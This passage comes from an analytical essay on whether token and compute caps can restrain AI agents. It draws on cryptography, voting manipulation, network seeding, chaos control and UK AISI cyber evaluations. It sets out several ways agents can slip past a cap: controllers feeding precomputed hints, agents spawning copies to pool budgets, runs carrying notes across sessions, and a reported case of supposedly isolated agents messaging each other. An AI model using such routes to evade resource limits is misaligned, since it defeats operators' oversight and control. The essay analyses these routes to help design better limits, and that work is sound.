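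The developer of such a model doesn't do all the work that goes into it. Sunehag reports that programmers and coding agents made 7.38 billion recorded changes to projects on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, and that selected public code goes into training data. Companies such as Scale AI also pay experts to design automatically scored practice tasks. A full account of the search behind one clever action would have to include some of this work.

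It is hard to see how a cap could include this earlier search. Counting all 24 years of Stockfish's computation against each game would put every game over its limit. Dividing the 24 years among a million games adds about 13 minutes to each, and that share approaches zero as people use the model more. Neither figure indicates how dangerous the next run will be.

The practical alternative is to treat the trained model as given and test what it can do within the proposed budget. This is feasible, though an operator would need to repeat it for each new model, since newer models often need fewer tokens for the same task. Under Sunehag's definitions, one successful run proves that a result takes at most a certain amount of work. To prove that it takes at least that much, the tester has to rule out every permitted input that might succeed with less. It is therefore hard to show by testing that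 a cap is tight enough, though a single run can show that it is too loose.

The tester also has to count resource use for exactly the components that make up the system being tested. Developers often run a language model inside a controller, a program that writes prompts, checks the answers and decides whether to try again. If the cap counts only the model's tokens, the controller can run a large calculation and give the model the result in a short hint that adds few tokens to the count.

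### Results that others have published

An agent without a table of its own can often use someone else's results. Sunehag gives the example of NumPy, a mathematical library for the programming language Python. A programmer who needs to solve a set of linear equations can call a NumPy function, which uses routines from an older library called LAPACK. The computer still has to do the calculation, but the programmer doesn't have to work out how.

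He also describes a recent, much larger case. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that about 10,000 of its agents had proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. The next day, other researchers posted a paper in which they used a language model to inspect the computer-checkable version of the proof, then built on the theorem to prove a further result.

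An agent limited to 100,000 tokens, as in Ye and Tan's example contract, would have had less than a millionth of that token budget. It couldn't have repeated the search, but it could have read and used the theorem. Similarly, one published sentence can supply all 20 bits needed to pick out one action in a million. The search engine that finds the sentence uses an index its owner computed in advance.

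A token cap counts the tokens an agent uses to find the right document, understand it and adapt it to its own target, but not the work that went into producing the document. An operator could limit the agent's reading to a few approved sources, or cut off the internet entirely. This is practical for jobs such as summarising a set of files, but much less so for a research assistant whose job is to find things. It also does nothing about results in the model's training data.

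Publishing an attack can also make it less useful, because defenders can learn of it and respond. After Adrian and colleagues disclosed Logjam, the major browsers stopped accepting short primes. An agent that looks up a powerful action may therefore find that it no longer works. But owners can be slow to respond. In March 2015, 8.4% of popular websites with encrypted connections still accepted export-grade keys from the 1990s, long after people knew they were weak.

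### Agents that pool their work

Several agents can combine their budgets, but a team uses some of its budget to coordinate. In a small example by Sunehag, a single process that holds two bits needs five operations to report whether they differ. Two separate components that hold one bit each need 13 operations if they have fixed roles, and 18 if they don't.

Teams of language-model agents seem to lose efficiency in a similar way. Sunehag cites the philosopher Toby Ord's analysis of OpenAI's published results on the SEC-Bench Pro benchmark. Ord estimated that four agents needed about twice as many total tokens as one agent to reach the same score, and sixteen agents about four times as many.

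This is why it matters whether the cap applies to each agent or to the whole team. Suppose a single agent needs 400,000 tokens to reach some score. On Ord's estimate, sixteen agents would need 1.6 million together, or 100,000 each. A cap of 100,000 tokens per agent would stop the lone agent well short of the score but let the team reach it, while a total cap of 400,000 would do the reverse. So a total cap puts teams at a disadvantage on this benchmark, while a per-agent cap rewards an agent for starting copies of itself.

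A team can also consist of successive runs of the same agent. If each run can read notes on which actions earlier runs ruled out, their many small budgets add up to one large one.

The notes can hold tools as well as findings. Suppose building a tool takes 50,000 tokens, maintaining it takes 100 tokens per task, and using it saves 500 tokens per task. By the kind of accounting that Sunehag sets out for long projects, the agent breaks even after 125 tasks. Every later task has 400 more tokens available for search than the operator intended, even if no run exceeds its limit.

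To cover these cases, a cap has to count the combined resource use of everything that can exchange information, for as long as the information lasts. One operator can do this for its own agents by metering the whole account, counting copies' use toward the agent that started them, and either deleting shared files between runs or capping the whole series of runs. But the operator has to know every channel through which the agents can communicate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents that OpenAI had thought were isolated from one another exchanged messages during an incident in July.

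Deleting the notes also has to be thorough. Sunehag describes a system that keeps a word both in shared storage and in a participant's memory. If either copy disappears, the next run restores it from the other, so an operator has to remove both at the same time. Clearing both also removes useful notes that long projects depend on.

Sunehag instead recommends that a person direct the agents, assign their tasks and keep control over any agreements they make with other agents. A single director makes the team's total resource use easier to meter, because work enters the team through known assignments. He cautions that the operator must also count routing, supervision and checking. An operator can limit how much its own agents read of an outside agent's messages, but it can't meter the search that produced them.

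## Whether hard search problems protect real systems

Cryptographers rely on hard search problems to keep messages secret, and election theorists once hoped that such problems would stop voters from misrepresenting their preferences. Researchers in two other fields study how to get a large effect from a small input, one by choosing whom to tell a piece of news and the other by steering a chaotic system with slight pushes. People in all four fields have worked out how much searching their problems take, and the amounts differ enormously.

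### A limit that holds for every attacker

Cryptographers have the kind of guarantee a cap needs, called concrete security, which states that no attacker who uses at most t steps succeeds with a probability above ε. *A Quantitative Method for Evaluating Security Boundaries in Quantum Key Distribution* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a designer chooses the most resources an attacker is assumed to have and the largest acceptable chance of success. If a scheme doesn't meet these limits, the designer can lengthen its key. An operator who caps an AI agent makes the same two choices but usually can't make the harmful action harder to find, and so can only lower the cap.

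*Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited* (2015) uses a definition in which a scheme has k bits of security if every attacker who takes s steps succeeds with probability below s/2^k. This is the blind-search limit T/N again, with 2^k places to look. Suppose the 100-megawatt data centre rated by NVIDIA could try a key with every four-bit operation, which is far faster than any real machine. After a year it would have about a 2 in 10 billion chance of breaking a 128-bit scheme, but it would break an 80-bit scheme in about ten minutes. A 128-bit scheme therefore doesn't need a cap on attackers, because none could do enough computation to complete the search.

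The exact definition deals with several problems that also arise with caps on AI agents. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, define a scheme's weakness as the largest advantage over guessing that any attacker within the stated resources can have, so the definition covers attacks nobody has thought of. They count the attacker's running time, its queries and the amount of text it sees separately, because genuine encrypted messages are usually harder to get than computation. They also add the length of the attacker's program to its running time. That total therefore includes the size of a stored table, such as Hellman's, but not the work of building it.

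Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, gives an example of what such a guarantee looks like. A message authentication code is a short tag that proves a message came from someone who holds the key. For a common way of making tags, an attacker who has seen q tagged messages of n blocks each can forge a new tag with a chance of at most

ε + (3q²n² + 1)/2^l,

where l is the cipher's block length in bits and ε is the chance of telling the cipher's output from random output with about the same resources. With 64-bit blocks and messages of 100 blocks, the second term is 0.16% after a million messages and 16% after ten million. A user who wants to keep it below 1% can work out that the key must be changed after about 2.5 million messages.

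Cryptographers can also check whether such a limit is needlessly strict by comparing it with known attacks. For one-block messages, this one guarantees no protection beyond about 2.5 billion messages, and Bellare mentions an attack that works after about 2^32 (4.3 billion). Someone testing an AI agent has attacks but no proof to compare them with.

The proofs, however, assume that the underlying cipher is hard to break. Bellare describes them as reductions, which show how to turn a program that forges tags into one that breaks the cipher. Nobody has proved the assumption, but cryptographers trust the cipher because many able people have tried to break it and failed.

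Cryptographers can make a claim about every attacker because of how they design the search. The key's owner picks it at random, so no attacker knows anything about it beforehand, however much they have read. In a good cipher, a wrong key that differs from the right one by a single bit also gives output that looks random, so a near miss doesn't help the attacker get closer. By contrast, an attacker looking for an email that might persuade an administrator to give away a password can draw on centuries of writing about persuasion, and can use the administrator's first reply to write a better second message.

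### What a little structure does

Cryptographers can also measure how much easier a search becomes when its structure isn't completely hidden. The eavesdropper's task in a Diffie–Hellman exchange is called the discrete logarithm problem, and the published results belong to a set called a group. Shoup's *Lower Bounds for Discrete Logarithms and Related Problems* proves that an algorithm that treats the group's members as meaningless labels needs on the order of √q operations, where q is the size of the group, assumed to be prime. The square root appears because the algorithm succeeds when two of its results match, and T results form about T²/2 pairs.

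Corrigan-Gibbs, Henzinger and Wu, in *The Structured Generic-Group Model*, let the algorithm exploit structure in a fraction δ of the group's members. They prove that its chance of success after T operations is at most on the order of

T²/q + δT.

For a group of about 2^256 members, the first term alone would require about 2^128 operations from an attacker. But if one member in 2^60 (about 10^18) has usable structure, the limit allows success after about 2^60 operations. Such structure can therefore reduce the necessary work by a factor of 2^68, or about 3 × 10^20. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues show that for some groups an algorithm nearly reaches the limit. They also find that S bits of precomputed advice multiply the first term by about S.

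Designers use longer keys to make up for known structure that attackers can exploit. NIST, the US standards agency, estimates in a December 2025 draft that 128-bit security takes a 256-bit key with elliptic curves, but a 3,072-bit key with the older kind of Diffie–Hellman exchange. For 256-bit security, the figures are 512 and 15,360 bits. The older kind uses ordinary whole numbers, and the fastest attacks on it rely on factoring them. The best known attacks on most standard elliptic curves treat the points on the curve only as labels.

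Structure that nobody has noticed is a bigger danger. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues say the right conclusion from a proof like Shoup's is that "any fast algorithm must be non-generic". Such a proof doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that uses unnoticed structure. Someone found such an algorithm for SIDH, a key-exchange method that Jao and De Feo proposed in 2011 as a defence against quantum computers. Castryck and Decru (2023) recount in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* that the best general attack took a number of steps proportional to the fourth root of the scheme's main parameter. For a version with a 434-bit parameter, that is about 5 × 10^32 steps. In July 2022 NIST advanced an encryption scheme built on SIDH to the fourth round of its competition for new standards.

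Soon afterwards, Castryck and Decru broke that version in about an hour on a single processor core, or roughly 10^13 processor cycles, which is within a laptop's capacity. They used extra information that the two parties publish during the exchange, a special property of the starting curve, and a theorem by the mathematician Kani. The attack depended on an idea that specialists had missed for 11 years and that anyone who reads the paper can now use.

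A cap set a little below what the best known method needs could suddenly become useless if the agent, or anyone whose work it can read, finds a better method. In cryptography, NIST warns that a key's protection may shrink or disappear as computers and methods of attack improve, and advises organisations to build systems in which they can replace algorithms. An operator could similarly review a cap whenever a new method appears, but only if they hear about it.

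### Elections that are hard to manipulate only in theory

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that under most voting rules, a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested that voting rules might still be protected if finding such a misreport takes too much computation. Researchers have spent decades testing this idea, which is close to the argument for caps.

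Researchers began by looking for voting rules that are NP-hard to manipulate. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Bartholdi and Orlin showed in 1991 that the single transferable vote is NP-hard to manipulate, even for one manipulator. Under this rule, voters rank the candidates, and the count repeatedly eliminates the weakest candidate and passes their votes to each voter's next choice. A manipulator has to foresee how a ranking will change the order of elimination. There are about 3.6 million possible rankings with ten candidates and about 2.4 × 10^18 with twenty.

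But NP-hardness describes the worst case. It means that every known fast method fails on some cases, which may be common or rare. A small example shows how rare they can be.

Suppose shareholders choose among plans A, B and C by veto. Each shareholder casts all their shares against one plan, and the plan with the fewest votes against it wins. A coalition of 30 shareholders wants A and knows how everybody else has voted. For A to win, the coalition must add at least x votes against B and at least y votes against C. The general version of this problem is NP-hard, because in the worst case the coalition has to divide its blocks of shares into two groups with exact totals.

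Let the coalition hold W votes altogether.

- If W is less than x + y, the coalition can't succeed.
- If W is at least x + y plus the largest single block, it can't fail. Members vote against B one after another until B has x votes. They overshoot by less than one block, so the rest have at least y votes to use against C.
- Only when W falls between these values does the exact division matter. If no block exceeds 1,000 votes, the 30 members can divide themselves in about a billion ways, but the votes against B can take at most 30,001 different totals. A program can check which totals are possible in about 900,000 steps, which takes a fraction of a second.

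The problem becomes truly hard only with many more members, each holding a number of shares dozens of digits long, which is more than any company has issued.

Research on typical cases has mostly pointed the same way. Conitzer and Sandholm argued in 2006 that no voting rule with certain natural properties can be hard to manipulate in most cases. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) continues the work of Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan's *Elections Can Be Manipulated Often* (2008). It proves that under any reasonable rule for three candidates, a randomly chosen voter who submits a random false ranking, without any search, has a non-negligible chance of gaining from it. The paper notes that this result can't settle whether manipulation is computationally hard with many candidates, because three candidates have only six possible rankings and trying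 them all is easy.

*Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) reports that Walsh found even the single transferable vote easy to manipulate in his experiments, and concludes that computational hardness is an ineffective barrier in many settings. In *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009), Walsh studied the veto rule and found hard cases only when the votes were strongly correlated and the rest of the election was deadlocked. Adding one voter who voted independently made the problem easy again.

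Supporters of the hardness approach responded to these objections. Walsh himself wrote that the theorems about easy manipulation were limited in scope, and that real elections differ from the models in size and in how votes are correlated. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) argues that a method that usually succeeds may still take so long on the remaining cases that its average running time isn't short. It also defends NP-hardness as a barrier because the manipulators would be software agents with "neither human intuition nor the computational ability to solve NP-hard problems".

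The objection about average running time matters to a theorist but hardly at all to an attacker, who can give up on a hard case and try another. A defender needs nearly every case that an attacker might choose to be hard. Cryptographers get this by drawing keys at random from a set in which, as far as anyone knows, almost every key is hard to find. The argument about software agents is also out of date, because today's language models can write and run the short program that solves typical cases of the shareholder problem.

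Because of this distinction, a proof of NP-hardness isn't enough to justify relying on a cap. An operator would need evidence that the problems an agent encounters are hard at their actual size.

### Choosing whom to tell

A few well-chosen people can spread a piece of news to thousands of others, so finding them is a search for high-leverage actions. Researchers call this the seeding problem, and the people who hear the news first are the seeds.

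Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos proved in 2003 that picking the best group of k seeds is NP-hard, but that a simple method gets close. It first picks the person who would spread the news furthest, then repeatedly adds the person who would increase the spread most. In their models, it reaches at least about 63% of the best possible spread, because each new seed adds no more than it would have added earlier.

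Even the simple method needs a map of who talks to whom. *Seeding Influential Nodes in Non-Submodular Models of Information Diffusion* (2013) compares strategies that need different amounts of information. Choosing the first people to inform at random takes only a list of names. Choosing the people with the most contacts takes some measure of prominence and often works better, though not always. The paper's own method did best in its tests, which included a model of the communication network in San Diego during the 2007 wildfires, but it needs the map. If the map were essential, a cap on observations would protect people well against a manipulative agent, since mapping a town might take thousands of interviews.

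Solving the hard search problem often isn't essential. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi showed that in a large network, a few more than k random seeds can do better than the best possible k seeds. As *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) describes their result, the number of extra seeds has to increase as the network grows, but it can increase as slowly as one likes.

A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose 30% of the people in a town are well placed, meaning that news they hear will reach most of the town. An agent with a perfect map of the town's social network needs to tell only one of them. An agent with no map that tells ten people at random has a 97% chance of reaching at least one, so the map saves about nine messages. With twenty people, the chance is 99.9%.

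An agent can sometimes make up for less searching by acting more. The operator has to limit both search and messages, because a cap on search alone lets this agent send ten messages instead of one, and a cap on messages alone lets it search for the best person to tell. Even then, an uninformed agent limited to one message has a 30% chance of success, because high-leverage people are common in this town.

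*Seeding with Costly Network Information* notes that its result describes averages over randomly generated networks and only covers news that reaches a sizable share of the network. Some behaviour spreads differently, because people adopt it only after several of their contacts have. For this case, *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017) compares random seeding with a method that first finds groups of people who tend to act alike. That method reaches around 80% of the best possible spread, while random seeding reaches only about 50%. Knowledge of the network therefore matters more for getting people to join something risky or unfamiliar than for passing on gossip, though even the best few seeds achieve little when people need to see a very large share of their contacts adopt.

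An agent can also get much of that knowledge by asking. In a village of 101 people where one shopkeeper knows everybody and the other 100 know only the shopkeeper, a randomly chosen villager is the shopkeeper about 1% of the time. If the agent asks a random villager to name a contact, it gets the shopkeeper 99% of the time. The answer supplies nearly all of the 6.7 bits needed to pick one person out of 101. Real networks are less extreme, but asking for a contact still tends to lead to well-connected people, because they appear on many other people's lists.

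*Influence maximization under limited network information* (2022) tested a refinement in simulations. The sender samples people at random, picks one random contact of each, and seeds the best-connected of those contacts. With some exceptions, this spread the news further than the other strategies that used equally limited information, including seeding the best-connected people in the original sample.

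Banerjee and colleagues asked villagers who would be good at spreading information. In a randomised trial in 521 villages in the Indian state of Haryana, they gave news of monthly immunisation camps either to people nominated by other villagers or to people picked at random. About 22% more children were vaccinated each month in the villages where nominated people received the news. The villagers had already done the search through ordinary conversation, so the researchers only had to ask a few questions.

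*Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* (2018) points out that some village studies didn't randomise how they chose seeds. These studies found more adoption where the seeds' contacts also knew one another, but couldn't establish whether the choice of seeds had caused it. The Haryana trial avoids this problem, though its 22% effect is modest compared with those that worry opponents of caps. It shows that finding better seeds takes few resources, but not that better seeds have enormous effects.

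### Steering chaos with small pushes

Chaotic systems are sensitive to small changes, which lets a controller achieve a lot with very little force. The same sensitivity limits prediction, so supporters of caps expect it to make powerful actions hard to find. But in 1990 Ott, Grebogi and Yorke published a method for controlling chaotic systems with small pushes, now called the OGY method. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, which are regular motions that the system would repeat forever if nothing disturbed it. The controller picks one of these orbits and keeps the system on it. In a system that already has a stable regular motion, by contrast, small pushes change the motion only slightly.

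The method works as follows.

1. The controller records the system's state each time it passes a chosen checkpoint, for example each time a swinging weight passes its lowest point. Mathematicians call this record a Poincaré section.
2. The controller looks through the record for states that are nearly the same at the next visit. They lie close to an unstable orbit.
3. From the behaviour near that orbit, the controller estimates how fast errors grow and how much the state shifts when a setting of the system changes slightly.
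4. The controller waits until the system comes close to the orbit by itself. At each visit from then on, the controller adjusts the setting just enough to cancel the error.

For example, suppose a number x between 0 and 1 changes at each step to r·x·(1 − x), with r set to 3.9. The sequence is chaotic, but x would stay at about 0.7436 forever if it landed exactly on the fixed value there. Near that value, an error e in x grows by a factor of 1.9 per step and changes sign. Raising r by a small amount d raises the next x by about 0.19d, so the controller cancels the error by changing r by about 10e.

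If r may change by at most 0.01, about a quarter of a percent, the controller can act only when x is within 0.001 of the target. The sequence takes hundreds of steps on average to come that close. Cutting the largest permitted push by a factor of ten makes the controller wait and observe about ten times longer. Capping the strength of each push therefore hardly restrains a controller that can wait, and a short time limit is more effective.

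*Control and Tracking of Unstable Orbits in Hamiltonian Flows* reports similar sizes in a simulation of an atom's electron in a magnetic field. The controller switched on when the system came within 0.001 of the target orbit, and its pushes never exceeded 0.01. Laboratory teams have used the method on a vibrating magnetic ribbon, an electrical circuit, a laser, a heated loop of fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction.

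This answers part of the question that Touchette and Lloyd's work left open, whether an agent could steer a real chaotic system with small pushes. In systems of this kind, an agent can do so while forecasting only one step at a time.

The method also has requirements that favour caps. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth--Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015), which applies it to keeping a spacecraft in orbit, stresses that the controller must gather information about the system and then wait for it to pass close to the desired motion. *Viewing the Efficiency of Chaos Control* warns that in some cases the region in which control works is so small that the controller needs a separate procedure to reach it. The OGY method can only hold the system in a motion that already exists inside the chaos, so a controller can't use it to force whatever outcome it likes. A laboratory circuit gives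 the controller plenty of data because it returns to the same neighbourhood thousands of times an hour, but a national economy or a war doesn't return nearly that often.

The best-known use of sensitive motion outside the laboratory is the flight of ISEE-3, a spacecraft that NASA launched in 1978 to study the solar wind from a point between the Earth and the Sun. In 1982 its controllers began using its remaining fuel to send it elsewhere. Small engine burns led to five passes behind the Moon, the last of them in December 1983 at a height of about 120 kilometres. The Moon's gravity then sent the craft away from the Earth, and in September 1985 it flew through the tail of Comet Giacobini–Zinner, becoming the first spacecraft to visit a comet.

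The burns were small, but the planners relied on a lot of information. They had the equations of gravity, accurate tables of the Moon's motion, computers to compare possible routes, and radio tracking to correct the course before an error at one pass grew much larger by the next. Generations of astronomers had already done much of this work. An agent with the same tables would need only to calculate the route and track the spacecraft.

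A controller that isn't given a system's equations has to learn them from data. *Data-Driven Stabilisation of Unstable Periodic Orbits of the Three-Body Problem* (2025) describes this as still a significant challenge for systems without friction, such as bodies moving under gravity.

### One password under four conditions

The search takes a great deal of work in cryptography and surprisingly little in the other three fields. The difference depends on whether the set of options has structure, whether failed attempts give feedback, and whether other people already know the answer. The ten-character password from the earlier example, with 32 possible symbols for each character, shows how much each of these matters.

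| What the agent has | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| A random password and a bare yes or no after each guess | 560 trillion |
| Structure: the password is on a list of a million common ones | 500,000 |
| Feedback: each reply shows how many characters are right before the first mistake | about 160 |
| An informant who will reveal it | one question |

The password is the same length in every row, but its length protects the owner only in the first row. Elections resemble the second row, because real elections have slack that a short program can exploit. Chaotic systems resemble the third, because the controller can see how large the remaining error is at each visit to the checkpoint. Villagers who know who the local gossips are fit the last row.

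An operator can sometimes deliberately make a powerful action hard to find by search. A bank can require a long random key for large transfers, make every failed attempt look the same, lock the account after three failures, and ensure that no employee can read the key. However capable the agent is, it then has to guess the key unless it finds a way around the lock. This protection is separate from the cap on the agent's resources, and it lets the operator set a higher cap.

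Many high-leverage actions, such as persuading a crowd or starting a rumour, can't be protected by a random key. An agent can learn how to do them from patterns that people have written down, from reactions to its attempts, and by asking the people involved. An operator therefore can't infer how much searching these actions require from the number of possible actions, and has to measure how much an agent achieves with a given budget.

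## How far token budgets hold AI agents back

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has compared how the same agents perform with small and large token budgets. Many of its tests involve hacking, because a computer can check whether an agent has succeeded. The tests measure how much a token cap reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks that AISI set, but they don't measure how much harm a capped agent could do.

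### A simulated attack on a company network

One of the tests, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked at how far five models got in five runs each of up to 100 million tokens. The oldest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and the newest was Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

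Three of the five models were still making progress when their budgets reached 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been unable to get much further with more tokens, while Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed a large share of the steps. The version of Mythos Preview in these runs was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks.

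In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished all 32 steps of the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A cap of 10 million would therefore have stopped every model tested from completing it, as supporters of caps would predict. But this is a single task, and an intruder who gets through half the steps may already have done some damage.

### Task length and budget size

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular, which also runs hacking tests, raised the budgets on their own private cyber tasks to 50 million tokens and 1,000 turns, respectively. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

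Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. An agent therefore needs exponentially more tokens for each further gain, which favors caps. But halving a cap removes only one such increment, so a cap has to be much smaller than what the agent would otherwise use before it makes a large difference.

AISI also estimated how the token budget affects a model's 80% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. For another recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

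The best models could complete tasks about 7 times longer with a budget 20 times larger. If the relation is a smooth power law, halving the budget shortens the longest feasible task by about a third. Ye and Tan's example contract allows 100,000 tokens, one twenty-fifth of AISI's small budget. On the same curve, the longest feasible task would be about 15 minutes, though that budget is well below the range AISI measured.

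The cap therefore limits agents, but the same cap limits them less as models improve. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every 8 months. The February estimate used a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens. Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

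To hold an agent to two-hour tasks, an operator would have to lower the cap as models improved. Under the power law above, the operator would need to cut the cap by about two-thirds each time task length at a fixed budget doubled. If it doubled every 4.7 months, the required cap would be about 15 times lower after a year. This rough extrapolation assumes that the cut works equally well at every size.

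Newer models also lose more from a cap. Over the past year, the trend at 50 million tokens was about 60% steeper than the trend at 2.5 million. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. A small cap therefore keeps the newest models from using a growing share of their ability. This is some reassurance to an operator who wants to restrain an agent, but it causes measurement error for an evaluator because, as AISI points out, a low score may only mean that the test ran out of tokens.

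The same token cap can also affect contemporary models very differently. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), which tests agents on designing the physical layout of analog circuits, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged a score of 0.75 using 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 averaged 0.48 using 34.5 million. A cap of 12 million tokens would have stopped GLM-5.3's average run about a third of the way through, but Astra's average run would have fit under it. A cap based on one model's token use can therefore be far too loose for another.

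### Why longer tasks take more tokens

AISI's best explanation for these results is that the tokens a task needs grow with the time it takes a person. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cyber tasks of its own, it found the fewest tokens that any agent it observed used to succeed. These minimums followed a power law in human time, with a fitted exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. At those exponents, a job that takes a person 40 hours would need between about 13 and 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour job.

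AISI also gives rounder figures: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. These rise much faster than the fitted exponent implies, since at an exponent of 1 an hour-long task needs only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The round figures are probably best read as very rough orders of magnitude.

The relation helps explain why small budgets cut off the longest tasks first. It also shows that tokens are not the only limit. If they were, a budget 20 times larger would have allowed tasks at least 20 times longer, but the best models reached tasks only 7 times longer. They presumably failed at longer tasks for other reasons, such as mistakes they didn't notice.

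Two smaller studies point the same way, but less precisely. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) covered 346 command-line tasks that at least one agent had solved without cheating. The successful run with the fewest output tokens used a median of 24,829 on the harder tasks and 12,388 on the easier ones. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) covered 3,840 attempts at 50 maths-based programming puzzles. Token use tended to be higher on puzzles that took the fastest people longer, but no single power law fitted all the attempts.

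By Sunehag's definitions, successful runs like these set only an upper limit on the least work, and a later system could need less.

Supporters of caps take the human-time relation to mean that a project that would take a person weeks, such as a long and complicated intrusion, needs a large token budget, so a low cap would cut it short. But the relation links tokens to how long a task takes a person, while the argument about caps depends on how large the task's effect is. A short task can have a huge effect, as the stolen password shows. Evidence on the resources used to find software flaws can help show whether more damaging discoveries take more tokens.

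### Where more tokens add little

McFadyen and colleagues also gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five sets of tasks outside hacking. They let each model revise its answer up to 999 times and stopped a run early if the model kept repeating the same answer. The table gives the average gain across models from raising a typical published budget to their own cap.

| Test | Typical budget, in tokens | Raised to | Average gain |
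|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

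The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test had only 12 problems. The software tests show little further gain partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's summary reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

HealthBench, which grades models' answers to medical questions against criteria written by doctors, is the exception. All six models had stopped improving within the usual budget, and 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, by running code or testing whether something functions, and helps little when feedback is weak or missing. Results on Humanity's Last Exam fit this account. When McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was right, the larger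 budget raised scores by 15.5 points, compared with 8.3 without that feedback.

An operator could therefore set a low cap on tasks without good feedback and lose very little useful work. The same reasoning suggests that a cap restrains an agent mainly on tasks where it can test its ideas. Persuading a stranger falls between these two kinds of task, since the agent learns something from a reply but can rarely repeat the conversation.

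HealthBench also shows that a cap on one kind of effort may not limit another. The models gained almost nothing from thinking longer within one run, but they gained a good deal from trying several times. Allowing a model to revise its answer raised its best score by about 14 points on average, and ten short runs beat one long run with the same total number of tokens once the total passed about 23,000. The ten-run result counts only the best of the ten answers, so it assumes that somebody can tell which is best. Still, an agent may get further by splitting its tokens across several attempts than by using them all in one.

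### Budgets that agents leave unused

A cap only restrains an agent that would otherwise have used more. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested agents that answer hard research questions by searching the web. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, allowed up to 100 searches and 100 page views per question, used about 14 searches and 1.4 page views on average. It stopped because it concluded that it had found the answer or was stuck. Raising the allowance from 10 searches to 100 increased its accuracy from 10.3% to 12.6%.

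With only 10 searches allowed and a short message stating how much of the budget remained, the agent answered 12.8% of questions correctly, about as well as it did with the larger allowance. So a cap set well above what an agent uses may look strict but change nothing, and an agent that is told how much budget remains can achieve more within the same cap. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may use more of their budgets.

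McFadyen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2026. When models got no feedback on their answers, fewer than 8% of runs on four of the five tests used up the budget. Most of the other runs on those tests ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. On the fifth test, TerminalBench, 34% of runs used up the budget. Supporters of caps can't treat an unspent budget as proof that the task was hard, because the agent may have had no new approaches to try or may have stopped too early.

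### One long run or several short ones

Whether a cap applies to each run or to the total matters for a single agent as well as for a team. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) measured how four coding agents improved between 100,000 and 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as fitting shapes into the smallest space. Every agent kept improving throughout, but by less and less.

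They compared each agent with a simple baseline that starts afresh on each attempt and keeps its best result. If one version of the baseline makes n attempts and another makes m, the first has the best result n/(n + m) of the time, whatever the distribution of scores, because every attempt is equally likely to be the best. Ten attempts therefore beat one about 91% of the time. Jones's toy game of drawing random numbers works the same way. The agents improved faster than this baseline at first, presumably because they learned from their own earlier work, but more slowly later.

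The researchers concluded that past a certain point an agent would do better to start again than to continue. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens across three fresh sessions beat a single session about 82% of the time and ten short sessions about 89% of the time. This is a further reason to cap the total across sessions, because an agent that can open new ones can stay in its most productive range of tokens.

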